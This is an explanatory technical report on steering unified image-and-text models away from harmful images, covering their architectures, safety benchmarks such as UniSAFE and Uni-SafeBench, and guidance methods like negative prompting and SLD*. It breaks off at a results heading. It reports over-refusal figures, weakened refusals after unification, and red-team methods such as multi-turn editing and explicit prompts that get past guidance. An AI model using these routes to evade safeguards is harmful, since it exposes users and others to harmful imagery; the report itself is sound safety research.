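# Steering unified image-and-text models away from harmful images

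## How one model produces both text and images, and where it can be steered

A unified model is a neural network that both reads and generates text and images. A user can ask it to explain a photograph, write a letter or draw a street scene, and it uses some or all of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for each task. Older products instead joined a language model to a separate image generator. Open unified models include Liquid, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and Emu3.5, which research groups in China released between late 2024 and late 2025.

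A unified model can produce harmful images, such as a sexual image of a real person or a diagram for making a weapon, as well as harmful text. Developers already train language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have built methods for keeping unwanted content out of diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. These methods are mature for diffusion models, but *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same line of work as largely unexplored for autoregressive generators, which produce an image one piece at a time, as a language model produces words. Whether a method works on a unified model depends a good deal on how that model generates images.

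### Images as tokens

A language model writes by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, each layer of the network computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, for each token. The network converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software samples the next token from them.

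To draw in the same way, the model needs a vocabulary for pictures. In *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), for example, a separate network called an image tokenizer divides a 512×512 image into a 32×32 grid and replaces each cell with one of 8,192 entries in a codebook of visual patches, which turns the picture into a sequence of 1,024 image tokens. *Liquid* adds the 8,192 image tokens to the input and output of an existing language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 text tokens and leaves the rest of the model's structure unchanged. After further training on text and captioned pictures, the model predicts image tokens as it predicts words, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

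Shakibania and colleagues write the process as a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}, c)$$

Here c is the text prompt and x is the sequence of N image tokens. The probability of the whole image is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on. In the basic scheme, a token stays fixed once sampled, so if the upper rows show the beginnings of a violent scene, every later prediction is conditioned on them.

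The model produces a full set of probabilities about a thousand times per image, so an intervention can act at every step. But it can't simply look for particular patch codes the way a text filter looks for particular words, because a single code has little meaning by itself. Shakibania and colleagues similarly argue that the regularities of an image become meaningful only when the decoder has the full sequence.

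Diffusion starts with an image of random noise. At each of many steps, the network estimates the noise across the whole image and the software removes some of it, until a clean image remains. Flow matching is closely related, but trains the network to predict the direction from noise to image. Halfway through either process, the entire picture exists in rough form, whereas autoregressive generation has typically finished the top half and not started the bottom. If a steering method nudges the whole picture a little at every denoising step, later steps can smooth out the result. Basic autoregressive generation has no later steps that revise what it has already produced.

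The boundary has exceptions. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (Peng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents UniAR, which has no explicit codebook. It represents image patches as 64-bit strings, which allows 2⁶⁴ possible codes, and predicts a 2×2 block of patches at once. *Ming-UniVision* (2025) describes an autoregressive model whose image tokens are continuous vectors, so it has no fixed list of options to choose from. *Emu3.5* (2025), by the Emu3.5 Team at the Chinese institute BAAI, includes an optional conversion that lets the model predict an image's tokens in parallel, which is about 20 times faster per image. A safety method designed for models that predict one token at a time would need some rework for any of these.

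### How much the text and image sides share

Researchers use the word "unified" loosely. *Architecture Decoupling Is Not All You Need For Unified Multimodal Model* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) orders unified models by how far their designers have separated the text and image sides. This ordering is also useful for safety, because the more the two sides share, the more likely a change to one is to affect the other.

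At the fully shared end, text and image tokens form one stream and pass through the same weights. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, place Liquid, Emu3.5 and UniAR in this group. UniAR differs slightly because four extra layers after the shared backbone serve only image generation, and a diffusion decoder turns the predicted tokens into pixels. The decoder receives no text, so the prompt can affect the picture only through the image tokens, where an intervention can reach it. Peng and colleagues contrast this with X-Omni, a similar model whose decoder also takes the text prompt. With that design, a method could remove unwanted content from the image tokens, but the prompt might still carry it into the final image.

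DeepSeek's *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one backbone but handles images in two ways. One encoder extracts meaning from input images, and a different tokenizer supplies the codes for images the model generates. Image prediction also has its own output layer. Chen and colleagues separated the encoders because understanding and generating images need different representations.

BAGEL, introduced by Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, goes further by copying all the trainable weights of a language model to make a second, full-size set for image generation. The original weights process text and the features of images the model reads, while the copy processes only the image being generated. At every layer, tokens processed by either set share one attention operation, through which each token's hidden state draws on the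 others. The model generates text token by token and images by rectified flow, a form of flow matching. In a trial on a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, this arrangement learned image generation better than a fully shared one, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the two objectives may pull the weights toward different regions of parameter space. The separation matters for safety because training the text weights to refuse leaves the image weights unchanged unless the developer trains those as well.

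| Model | How it represents a generated image | What text and image generation share | What image generation has to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 1,024 tokens for 512×512 pixels, codebook of 8,192 | Backbone, vocabulary and output layer | Tokenizer and decoder |
| Emu3.5 | Codebook of 131,072, beside 151,854 text tokens | Backbone and vocabulary | Tokenizer and decoder |
| UniAR | 256 prediction steps for 1,024×1,024 pixels, 64-bit codes | Backbone | Four layers, output layer, diffusion decoder |
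| Janus-Pro | 576 tokens for 384×384 pixels, codebook of 16,384 | Backbone | Tokenizer, output layer, decoder |
| BAGEL | Continuous values refined by rectified flow | Attention between the two sets of weights | A full-size set of weights |

Other systems besides BAGEL, such as OmniGen2 and BLIP3-o, pair a frozen language model with a diffusion model trained to generate images from its output. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits that change a model's text also change its images, using these two models and a third, Ovis-U1. They edited weights so that the model would assert a new fact in text, for instance that apples are blue, and then asked for a picture with a prompt that left the colour open. The edits worked in text up to about 92% of the time, but the best overall result for images was 18.5%. Where a projection layer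 connects the language model to the image generator, the edit could weaken before reaching the generator. The study tested factual edits rather than refusal, and its results may not hold for one-stream models, but they show that an edit that succeeds in text can have little effect on images.

Using the same weights for two tasks does not guarantee that a model handles them in the same way. Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly text and image tokens interact through attention in each layer, both when a model generates images and when it answers questions about them. Layers with strong interaction in one task tended to have weak interaction in the other. This held regardless of how much the models separated the two tasks, including in Emu3, which uses the same weights for both.

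Less is public about proprietary systems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) calls the company's image generator "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasts it with the diffusion-based DALL·E. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that training covered the joint distribution of online images and text. But the addendum also describes the chat model calling an image generation tool, so it is unclear how many weights the two share. Deng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 remained undisclosed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) names two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, but still does not describe the architecture of either. Outside researchers have no access to the internals of these products and can test them only with all their filters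 in place, so experiments on hidden states and weights need open models.

### Three ways an image begins

In many setups, the interface forces the model to generate an image. UniAR's training format puts the text prompt first, then a marker that switches on image generation, then the image's height and width in tokens, then the image itself. Liquid's format has a comparable marker between text and image. If the surrounding software inserts that marker whenever a user asks for an image, the model starts generating the image without a chance to refuse in text, however reliably it refuses in conversation. It can still generate a harmless image. In principle, it could also generate an image of a written refusal, since recent generators render text well. OpenAI tested the Images 2.5 models for dangerous knowledge by having them write their answers inside an image.

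Alternatively, the model can start an image itself. In a one-stream model, the marker that opens an image is a token in the vocabulary, so after reading a request the model can assign some probability to that marker and some to the first word of a refusal. Emu3.5, which was trained on video frames interleaved with transcripts, generates sequences in which text and images alternate. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which introduces the safety benchmark Uni-SafeBench, reports that a unified model named Tar occasionally emitted image-related tokens even on text-only tasks.

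In the remaining arrangement, a chat model writes a request and a separate model generates the image. OpenAI's addendum lists the chat model as the "first line of defense" because it can refuse to trigger image generation. This is an ordinary text refusal, in which the chat model writes an apology instead of a tool call.

Declining in words therefore requires a text step between the request and the picture. A developer who forces image mode can restore this step by having the model write before it draws, as BAGEL does when it reasons about a prompt first. Writing first may also affect the picture. When Gao and colleagues had their edited models state the relevant knowledge in words before drawing, image accuracy rose by as much as 18.6 percentage points. A model that never refuses an image request in a safety test may have had no opportunity to refuse.

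### Where an intervention can act

The prompt is the outermost point where a developer can steer the model. The developer can block a request, rewrite it or add instructions without changing the network. But prompt checks can miss harm that arises only from the combination of an image and text. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for unified models, tests for this by pairing an innocuous photograph with an innocuous instruction.

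A developer can change a model's hidden states while it generates. The usual method replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α is its strength. Zeng and colleagues compute such vectors by averaging the difference in hidden states between paired examples, such as a happy person and a sad person. In a one-stream model, the same addition works on both text and image tokens. In BAGEL, the developer must choose which of the two sets of weights to steer.

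The next place to steer the model is its token probabilities. Before sampling an image patch, the software can lower the scores of patches that an unwanted prompt would make more likely, which is the idea behind negative prompting. Diffusion and flow models have no token probabilities for images, so the equivalent is to adjust the network's prediction at each denoising step.

A developer can also retrain the model's weights, as in concept erasure, so that the change is part of the model file. This matters most for open models, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the prompt filter and the steering code. Shakibania and colleagues argue that erasure is much harder to get around than steering during generation, though a user who has the weights can retrain them again.

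Last, an output classifier can examine the finished image and withhold it. This works with any architecture because the classifier needs only the pixels, but the system has already done all the computation to generate the image. Commercial products intervene at several of these points. OpenAI's Images 2.5 checks the request before the image model receives it, checks any uploaded images, and checks the result.

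### Declining, drawing something safer, and being unable

A system given a harmful request may decline it, with a written refusal or a blocked output, or draw a safer version of the scene. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that the company trained a "thinking" mode to turn unsafe requests into safe images. On prompts designed to elicit violations, 6.7% of that mode's images broke policy before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

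A model may also seem safe because it can't draw the harmful thing at all, but that safety goes away when the next version draws better. Lee and colleagues' judges score a refusal 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a highly harmful one 3. On a task that asks for text about an image, the small unified model Show-o produced no harmful answers, but its average score was 1.00, so it practically never refused. Its answers were most likely harmless because a model of that size followed the instructions poorly. GPT-5 failed 5.5% of the time on the same task, but its average of 0.42 means that it refused often. To separate alignment from incompetence, Lee and colleagues also compare an external judge's verdict with the model's own assessment.

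### Measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that yield a harmful output. Another model now usually judges which outputs are harmful. Lee and colleagues average the verdicts of three AI judges, whose severity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.96 on a sample. A refusal, a safer picture and a failed attempt all lower ASR by the same amount.

Concept detection rate (CDR) is a narrower measure, the share of generated images in which a detector finds the unwanted concept. Shakibania and colleagues detect nudity with NudeNet, which flags exposed intimate body parts, and a brand logo by a majority vote of three vision-language models. CDR leaves out any instance the detector misses. It also falls if a safety method merely ruins the images so that the detector finds nothing in them.

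For that reason researchers usually report image quality alongside it, most often as the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained image-recognition network converts each image into a vector of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those vectors for reference images (r) and generated ones (g):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

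A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to the reference images. The score depends heavily on the test set and sample size, so it is safe to compare only within one study. Wu and colleagues report an FID of 5.47 for Liquid on the image collection MJHQ-30K, and Shakibania and colleagues report 14.24 for unmodified Liquid on a 10,000-image subset of the same collection. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt. The CLIP score estimates that.

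Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. OpenAI's addendum shows why it should be measured alongside the others. On prompts from human testers who were trying to break the system, filters on prompts and images, without the chat model's refusals, let through unsafe output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding those refusals lowered unsafe output to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, adding them had little effect. Unsafe output fell from 7.1% to 6.8%, and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%.

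## How often unified models produce harmful images compared with harmful text

Most of the unified models tested produce harmful images more often than harmful text. The main evidence comes from two benchmarks, UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench. Both found that open models do not refuse to generate harmful images, but they differ on the size of the gap between images and text. For BAGEL, they disagree about which is harmful more often.

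### How UniSAFE tests the two outputs

Lee and colleagues released UniSAFE in March 2026, with 6,802 test cases across seven tasks. In four tasks, the model produces an image: generating one from a text prompt, editing a picture, composing a new picture from two supplied ones, and editing over four turns of conversation. In the other three, it produces text in response to a written request, a request written inside a picture, or a picture and a written question together.

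Each case starts from a trigger, the smallest element that makes a request unacceptable, such as "knife attack". For the image tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro places the trigger in an ordinary setting to make a target, such as two people in a kitchen, one threatening the other with a knife. It then works backwards from the target to the inputs for each task. For text-to-image, the prompt is the description of the target. For editing, the inputs are a harmless picture and a harmless-sounding instruction. For multi-turn editing, the conversation starts with a safe scene and moves toward the target in small steps. Two experts reviewed every case, and a third settled disagreements.

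The four image tasks share the same targets, so a difference between their scores reflects how the user asks. Image and text scores are less comparable because UniSAFE uses separate targets for them, 781 for images and 1,226 for text. Malware, scams and exposure of personal data are categories only for text, while misuse of logos and of people's likenesses is a category only for images.

The three AI judges are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The ASR gives each category of harm equal weight. The judges' correlation of 0.962 with human raters is across 20 averages, one for each task that each of three tested models supports. It shows that people and judges agree about which combinations of model and task are worse, but not that they agree about each image. The judges also differ in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 41.1% of the images that OmniGen2 drew from text prompts as harmful,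 while GPT-5 nano rated 76.4% as harmful, so differences between the tested models are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

### The size of the gap

The table gives the ASR in percent for the 12 systems that took both text-to-image and text-to-text requests. A dash marks a task that the system does not support.

| Model | Text to image | Image editing | Image composition | Multi-turn editing | Text to text | Request written in an image | Image and question |
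|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | – | 50.3 | 22.6 | 36.3 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 | 44.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 43.3 |
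| UniPic2.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | – | 42.7 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| SEED-X | 57.8 | 44.4 | – | 23.0 | 45.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | – | – | – | 47.7 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Show-o | 60.6 | – | – | – | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Show-o2 | 65.8 | – | – | – | 54.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 |

Of the 12 models, 11 had a higher ASR for text-to-image than for text-to-text, and the median gap was 12.5 percentage points. BAGEL (66.8% for images and 54.5% for text) and Janus-Pro (64.1% and 50.3%) are typical. GPT-5 had the lowest rates for both images and text, but its image rate was more than four times its text rate. Nexus-GEN is the exception, with 42.6% for images and 43.1% for text.

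The gaps for GPT-5, BAGEL and Janus-Pro appear with every judge, but Gemini's depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in effect judging its own text, rated 22.6% of the text answers and 45.4% of the images harmful, while GPT-5 nano rated 52.3% and 48.9% harmful. Human raters gave Gemini's text answers an average severity of 1.69 on the three-point scale, compared with 1.42 for its text-to-image outputs. The Gemini row is also poor evidence about what happens inside one unified model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text.

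Show-o has the largest gap between text-to-image and text-to-text ASR, 45 points, mostly because it generates text poorly. Its successor, Show-o2, starts from a stronger language model, Qwen2.5 instead of Phi-1.5. The gap shrank to 12 points because Show-o2 produced far more harmful text: its text-to-text ASR was 54.1%, up from 15.5%, while its text-to-image ASR rose only from 60.6% to 65.8%.

### Low scores on the harder image tasks

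Lee and colleagues conclude that image tasks are consistently riskier than text tasks, but three of the models they tested score higher on text when averaged over every task (higher scores mean more risk). Nexus-GEN averages 32.6% on image tasks and 42.5% on text tasks, UniWorld-V1 42.4% and 46.8%, and OmniGen2 36.1% and 37.2%. These are the only open models in the benchmark that support image composition, and their low scores on composition and multi-turn editing pull their image averages down. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 scored higher than all three on composition, and Gemini scored much higher on multi-turn editing.

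Lee and colleagues suspect that the weaker models scored low because they failed to follow the instructions and drew something harmless by accident. Refusal can't explain the low scores, because the researchers saw no refusals from the open models, whereas the commercial systems blocked many requests.

UniSAFE's shared targets let us check this. OmniGen2 produced a harmful image for 55.8% of the targets when the prompt described them outright, so it could draw much of this material. When a four-turn conversation led up to the same targets, the rate fell to 17.4%, although the model never refused. It most likely lost track of the edits or missed what they implied together, but this is an inference, because UniSAFE doesn't separately score whether each image followed its instructions. BAGEL's rate fell only from 66.8% to 60.2%.

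Lee and colleagues also report, on much thinner evidence, that more capable models are more dangerous. They found a correlation of 0.53 between image ASR and GenEval, a test of how accurately a model draws what a prompt describes, and one of 0.96 between text ASR and MMMU, a test of reasoning about images. They list only four models for this analysis. If image ASR is averaged over all the image tasks they list for each model, its correlation with GenEval becomes slightly negative, because UniWorld-V1 scores high on GenEval but has a low ASR on composition and multi-turn editing.

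### Whether unification weakens the language model underneath

Developers usually build a unified model by training a finished language model further on images. If that training weakens the refusals the language model had learned, the unified model will write harmful text more readily, and the gap between its rates of harmful text and harmful images will narrow without its images becoming any safer.

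*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* tests this with Uni-SafeBench, which contains 2,939 malicious requests. Of these, 630 ask for text, 390 ask for an image, 229 ask for an edit to an image, and the other 1,690 are questions about images. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks whether each output is harmful given what the user wanted, and whether it is harmful on its own. An output counts as safe only if it passes both checks. The judge matched human labels about 94% of the time on each check, but it was more lenient than a larger model from the same family. On the first check, it judged 23.3% of outputs harmful, while the larger model judged 31.2% harmful.

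The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 98.1% of the malicious text requests. Among unified models that started from it, Show-o2 gave safe answers to 89.4%, Tar-7B to 66.0% and BAGEL to 51.4%. Learning to read images does not necessarily cause such a drop, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images but writes only text, gave safe answers to 98.7%.

The loss is visible at the first token of the answer. On the 630 text requests, Qwen2.5-7B put about 94% of its probability on tokens that typically open a refusal. Tar-7B put 17% on those tokens, and BAGEL about 0.002%. The first token only loosely predicts the rest of the answer, since the judge classed just 27% of Qwen2.5-7B's complete answers as explicit refusals. Still, the choice of measure is unlikely to explain a drop from 94% to about 0.002%.

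It is less clear that unification itself caused this. Many kinds of further training can weaken a model's refusals, and the study has no comparison model that received the same amount of extra training without image generation. Show-o2 and BAGEL also started from the same language model but ended 38 points apart, so the details of training evidently matter a lot. BAGEL has separate weights for generating images, but its text still became less safe.

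Janus-Pro is weaker evidence that unification reduces safety than *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* suggests. The paper compares Janus-Pro, which was safe on 63.5% of text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which was safe on 97.8%. But Janus-Pro started from a base model without safety training, so it had little alignment to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base, which started from the same base model and can't generate images, was safe on 64.8%.

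The pattern is different for images. The next table subtracts each safe rate from 100% to show the percentage of requests whose output the judge did not pass as safe.

| Model | Malicious text requests | Malicious text-to-image requests |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | 10.6 | 34.1 |
| Tar-1.5B | 12.4 | 31.3 |
| Harmon | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| BAGEL | 48.6 | 36.4 |
| Emu3 | 82.7 | 29.2 |
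| JanusFlow | 83.8 | 23.8 |

The models' rates of harmful text range from 10.6% to 83.8%, while their rates of harmful images all fall between 23.8% and 36.4%. None of these models refused any text-to-image requests, so whether a model produces harmful images or harmful text more often depends almost entirely on how often it refuses text requests. Show-o2 explicitly refused 51.9% of text requests and, as expected, produced harmful images much more often than harmful text. Emu3 refused 2.1% and produced harmful text much more often than harmful images.

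BAGEL's images were harmful less often than its text in Uni-SafeBench, but more often in UniSAFE. Its text rates were similar, at 54.5% in UniSAFE and 48.6% in Uni-SafeBench, while its image rates were 66.8% and 36.4%. The benchmarks use different prompts and judges, and neither study separates their effects. For Show-o2, the text rates differ instead, at 54.1% in UniSAFE and 10.6% in Uni-SafeBench. UniSAFE hides its text requests inside innocent-sounding tasks such as translating a sentence, whereas Uni-SafeBench draws partly on AdvBench, a public collection of blunt harmful requests. Show-o2 may have retained enough refusal behavior to reject the blunt requests.

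Some of the safe images probably also reflect a failure to draw what was requested. BAGEL produced safe images for 82.2% of text-to-image requests that threatened someone's privacy, perhaps because it can't draw recognisable individuals. For self-harm requests, which don't require a recognisable person, only 20% of its images were safe.

Uni-SafeBench also offers a more direct comparison for Google's system than UniSAFE does, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, produced both the text and the images. In context, the judge rated 0.8% of its text answers, 19.5% of its images and 45.4% of its edits as harmful. The gap within this product is large, though any filters around the model contribute to these figures.

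### Unified models compared with diffusion models

Unified models might also produce harmful images more often than the image generators they are replacing. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (CVPR 2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues compared five unified models (BAGEL, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. They turned off all external safety filters and gave each model 1,184 prompts, including toxic posts from the message board 4chan and user prompts from an image-sharing site. Each model generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880 across the seven models. OpenAI's Moderation API labelled the images safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human labels on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

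The unified models generally produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. On 30 prompts that Leng and colleagues rewrote as long, detailed sentences, an average of 61.3% of Janus-Pro's images were unsafe, compared with 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo. TokenFlow had the lowest rate of the unified models at 30.0%, slightly above Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Much of this difference comes from the diffusion models failing to draw anything usable. Given slang or a complicated sentence, they often produced garbled patches or a picture of illegible writing, which the classifier labeled safe. To measure this, Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 4chan prompts and wrote a harmless version of each. The damage affected 80.0% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless ones, compared with 4.5% and 4.0% of BAGEL's. Harmless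 wording hardly changed these rates, so the diffusion models failed because they couldn't parse the prompts, not because the words were unsafe.

When the long prompts were translated into Chinese, neither diffusion model produced unsafe images, and their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the prompts, while 24.3% of VILA-U's images were still unsafe. Leng and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the unified models' better comprehension rather than worse alignment. They also found that detectors of AI-generated images had more trouble with the unified models' pictures.

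The ranking is less certain than the averages make it look. Under a second classifier, which agreed with human judgments only 73.5% of the time, Janus scored 31.3% on the long prompts, below two models in the diffusion group, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (38.3%) and FLUX.1-schnell (35.0%). The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the image-generation method, because BAGEL, one of the unified models, uses flow matching. The unified models all use a language model to understand the prompt, and a diffusion generator with an equally good language model might be no safer.

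### Figures for systems released in 2026

The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, gives newer figures for a complete product with its filters on. OpenAI tested it with prompts it had designed to produce images that violate its policies. An unsafe image reached the user for 1.09% of these prompts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The rate for the earlier Images 2.0 was 1.64% on the same test, and neither difference from it was statistically significant.

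Blocking accounts for a good part of these low rates. With Sunburst, the system blocked 21.9% of the prompts and produced a safe image for 77.0%. For sexual content, it blocked 89.1% and showed an unsafe image for 0.52%. Its worst category was help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where it blocked 10.2% and showed an unsafe image for 2.86%. These numbers aren't comparable with the 26.4% that UniSAFE found for GPT-5, because OpenAI used its own prompts, policies and grader.

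The prompts were deliberately hard, so the rates are also a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026), which announces the next version, puts the total at 4 billion images a week.

The Images 2.5 card has no text results for comparison. OpenAI reports safety tests of its chat models in separate documents, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. *TYPO* (2026), published in July, provides the most direct comparison on a 2026 system. In its tests, one Gemini 3.1 image model fulfilled the same harmful requests an average of 43.8 percentage points more often as images than as text.

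## Negative prompting and other guidance during generation

A developer can steer what a model generates without changing its weights, usually by running the model more than once at each step with different prompts and combining the predictions. Researchers have now tested two such methods from diffusion models, negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, on unified models. Both build on classifier-free guidance, which Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro already use by default to make images follow their prompts.

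### Classifier-free guidance

Guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to image x when the prompt is empty, and p(c | x) the probability that prompt c fits that image. Multiplying p(x) by p(c | x) raised to a power η favours images that fit the prompt, and does so more strongly as η grows. An older technique, which *SafeCFG* (2024) describes, needed a separate classifier to estimate p(c | x). But by Bayes' rule p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and the image model can estimate both of those itself. Taking logarithms gives:

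$$\log \tilde{p}(x) = \log p(x) + \eta\,[\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)] + \text{constant}$$

At η = 1, the guided prediction is the model's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the prediction moves further in the direction set by the prompt. During training, developers delete the captions from a random share of the examples so that one network learns to predict both with and without a prompt.

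In an autoregressive model, the logits are log probabilities up to a constant that all tokens share, so the same rule applies to the scores for the next image token:

$$z = z_\varnothing + \eta\,(z_c - z_\varnothing)$$

z_c is the model's scores given the user's prompt, and z_∅ is its scores given an empty prompt. The model computes both from the same partly drawn image. The default η is 7 for Liquid, 5 for Janus-Pro and 3 for Emu3-Gen, the version of the unified model Emu3 tuned to generate images. Diffusion models use the same formula with the predicted noise ε in place of z, because the predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log probability.

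### Negative prompting

Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt with a description of what the picture should not contain:

$$z = z_{neg} + \eta\,(z_c - z_{neg})$$

Suppose a model is drawing a soda can and has three candidates for the next token: part of a logo, plain metal and background. With the user's prompt, their scores are (2, 1.5, 0). With the negative prompt "Coca-Cola logo", they are (3, 0.5, 0). At η = 2, the logo's new score is 3 + 2(2 − 3) = 1 and the metal's is 0.5 + 2(1.5 − 0.5) = 2.5, while the background stays at 0. After a softmax, the logo's probability is 17%, down from 57% with the user's prompt alone, and plain metal's is 77%, up from 35%.

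For η = 2, the rule makes each token's new probability proportional to p_c² / p_neg. This suppresses tokens that are more likely under the negative prompt than under the user's prompt, and boosts those that are less likely. The rule can therefore make unwanted content more likely when the user asks for it by name. If the prompt is "a close-up of the Coca-Cola logo" and the scores are (4, 0.5, 0), the same negative prompt changes them to (5, 0.5, 0), and the logo's probability rises from 95% to 98%. A larger η raises it further. The method works best on content that the user did not ask for, or asked for only indirectly.

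Negative prompting also affects harmless requests. *SafeCFG* points out that negative guidance with a constant strength pushes on every concept equally. Even a picture of a landscape moves away from what the negative prompt would have produced. The method also replaces the empty prompt, so users can no longer use that slot for their own negative prompts, such as "blurry".

### Safe Latent Diffusion and its adaptation to image tokens

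Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, tried to make the correction more selective. Their method keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, conditioned on a list of unwanted content that runs from "hate, harassment, violence" to "brutality, cruelty". With ε_p, ε_S and ε_∅ as the predicted noise for the user's prompt, the unsafe list and the empty prompt, the guided prediction is:

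$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The factor μ sets the strength of the correction separately for each element of the image. It is zero wherever ε_p − ε_S is at or above a threshold λ, which leaves that element alone. Elsewhere it equals s_S · |ε_p − ε_S|, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula has a "max" where the released code takes the minimum, as Shakibania and colleagues noticed when they adapted it.)

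The method also relies on the many steps of diffusion. A warm-up period leaves the first steps unguided so that the picture's composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens the correction for elements that need it repeatedly. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from weak to maximum. The weak setting removes superficial blood, for instance, but removing serious injuries requires a stronger one.

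I2P is a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, although only 1.5% of the prompts are themselves toxic. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time. Negative prompting reduced this to 18%, about the same as the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (19%), whose strong and maximum settings reduced it to 13% and 9%. The classifier used to detect inappropriate images had a false positive rate of roughly 9%, so few such images may have remained at the maximum setting. FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, but in a user study, participants rated the guided images as good as the originals or better about 64% of the time.

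For autoregressive models, Shakibania and colleagues had to drop the warm-up and the momentum. A warm-up would leave the top rows of the image unprotected, and momentum has nothing to act on because each token is final once sampled. Their version, SLD*, applies the remaining formula to logits. Because logits differ by much larger amounts than noise predictions do, a search over more than 100 configurations led them to a threshold of 1 and a scale of 3, compared with the ranges of 0 to 0.03 and 100 to 3,000 recommended for the original method.

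In the drinks can example, suppose the empty prompt gives scores of (0.5, 1, 0), and keep a guidance scale of 2. Ordinary classifier-free guidance would raise the logo's probability to 80%. With SLD*, the logo gets the full correction of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, because its score is 1 point lower with the user's prompt than with the unsafe prompt, which puts the difference under the threshold. The logo's final score is 0.5 + 2(1.5 − 2.5) = −1.5, and its probability falls to 3%. The metal gets no correction, because its score is higher with the user's prompt than with the unsafe prompt by exactly the threshold of 1.

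SLD* can also act where negative prompting backfires. If the logo scores half a point higher under the user's prompt than under the unsafe prompt, the difference is below the threshold, so SLD* still lowers the logo's score. But the correction shrinks to zero as the two scores become equal, and it switches off once the score under the user's prompt is higher by 1 point or more, so very explicit requests get past it too.

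### Results on Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro

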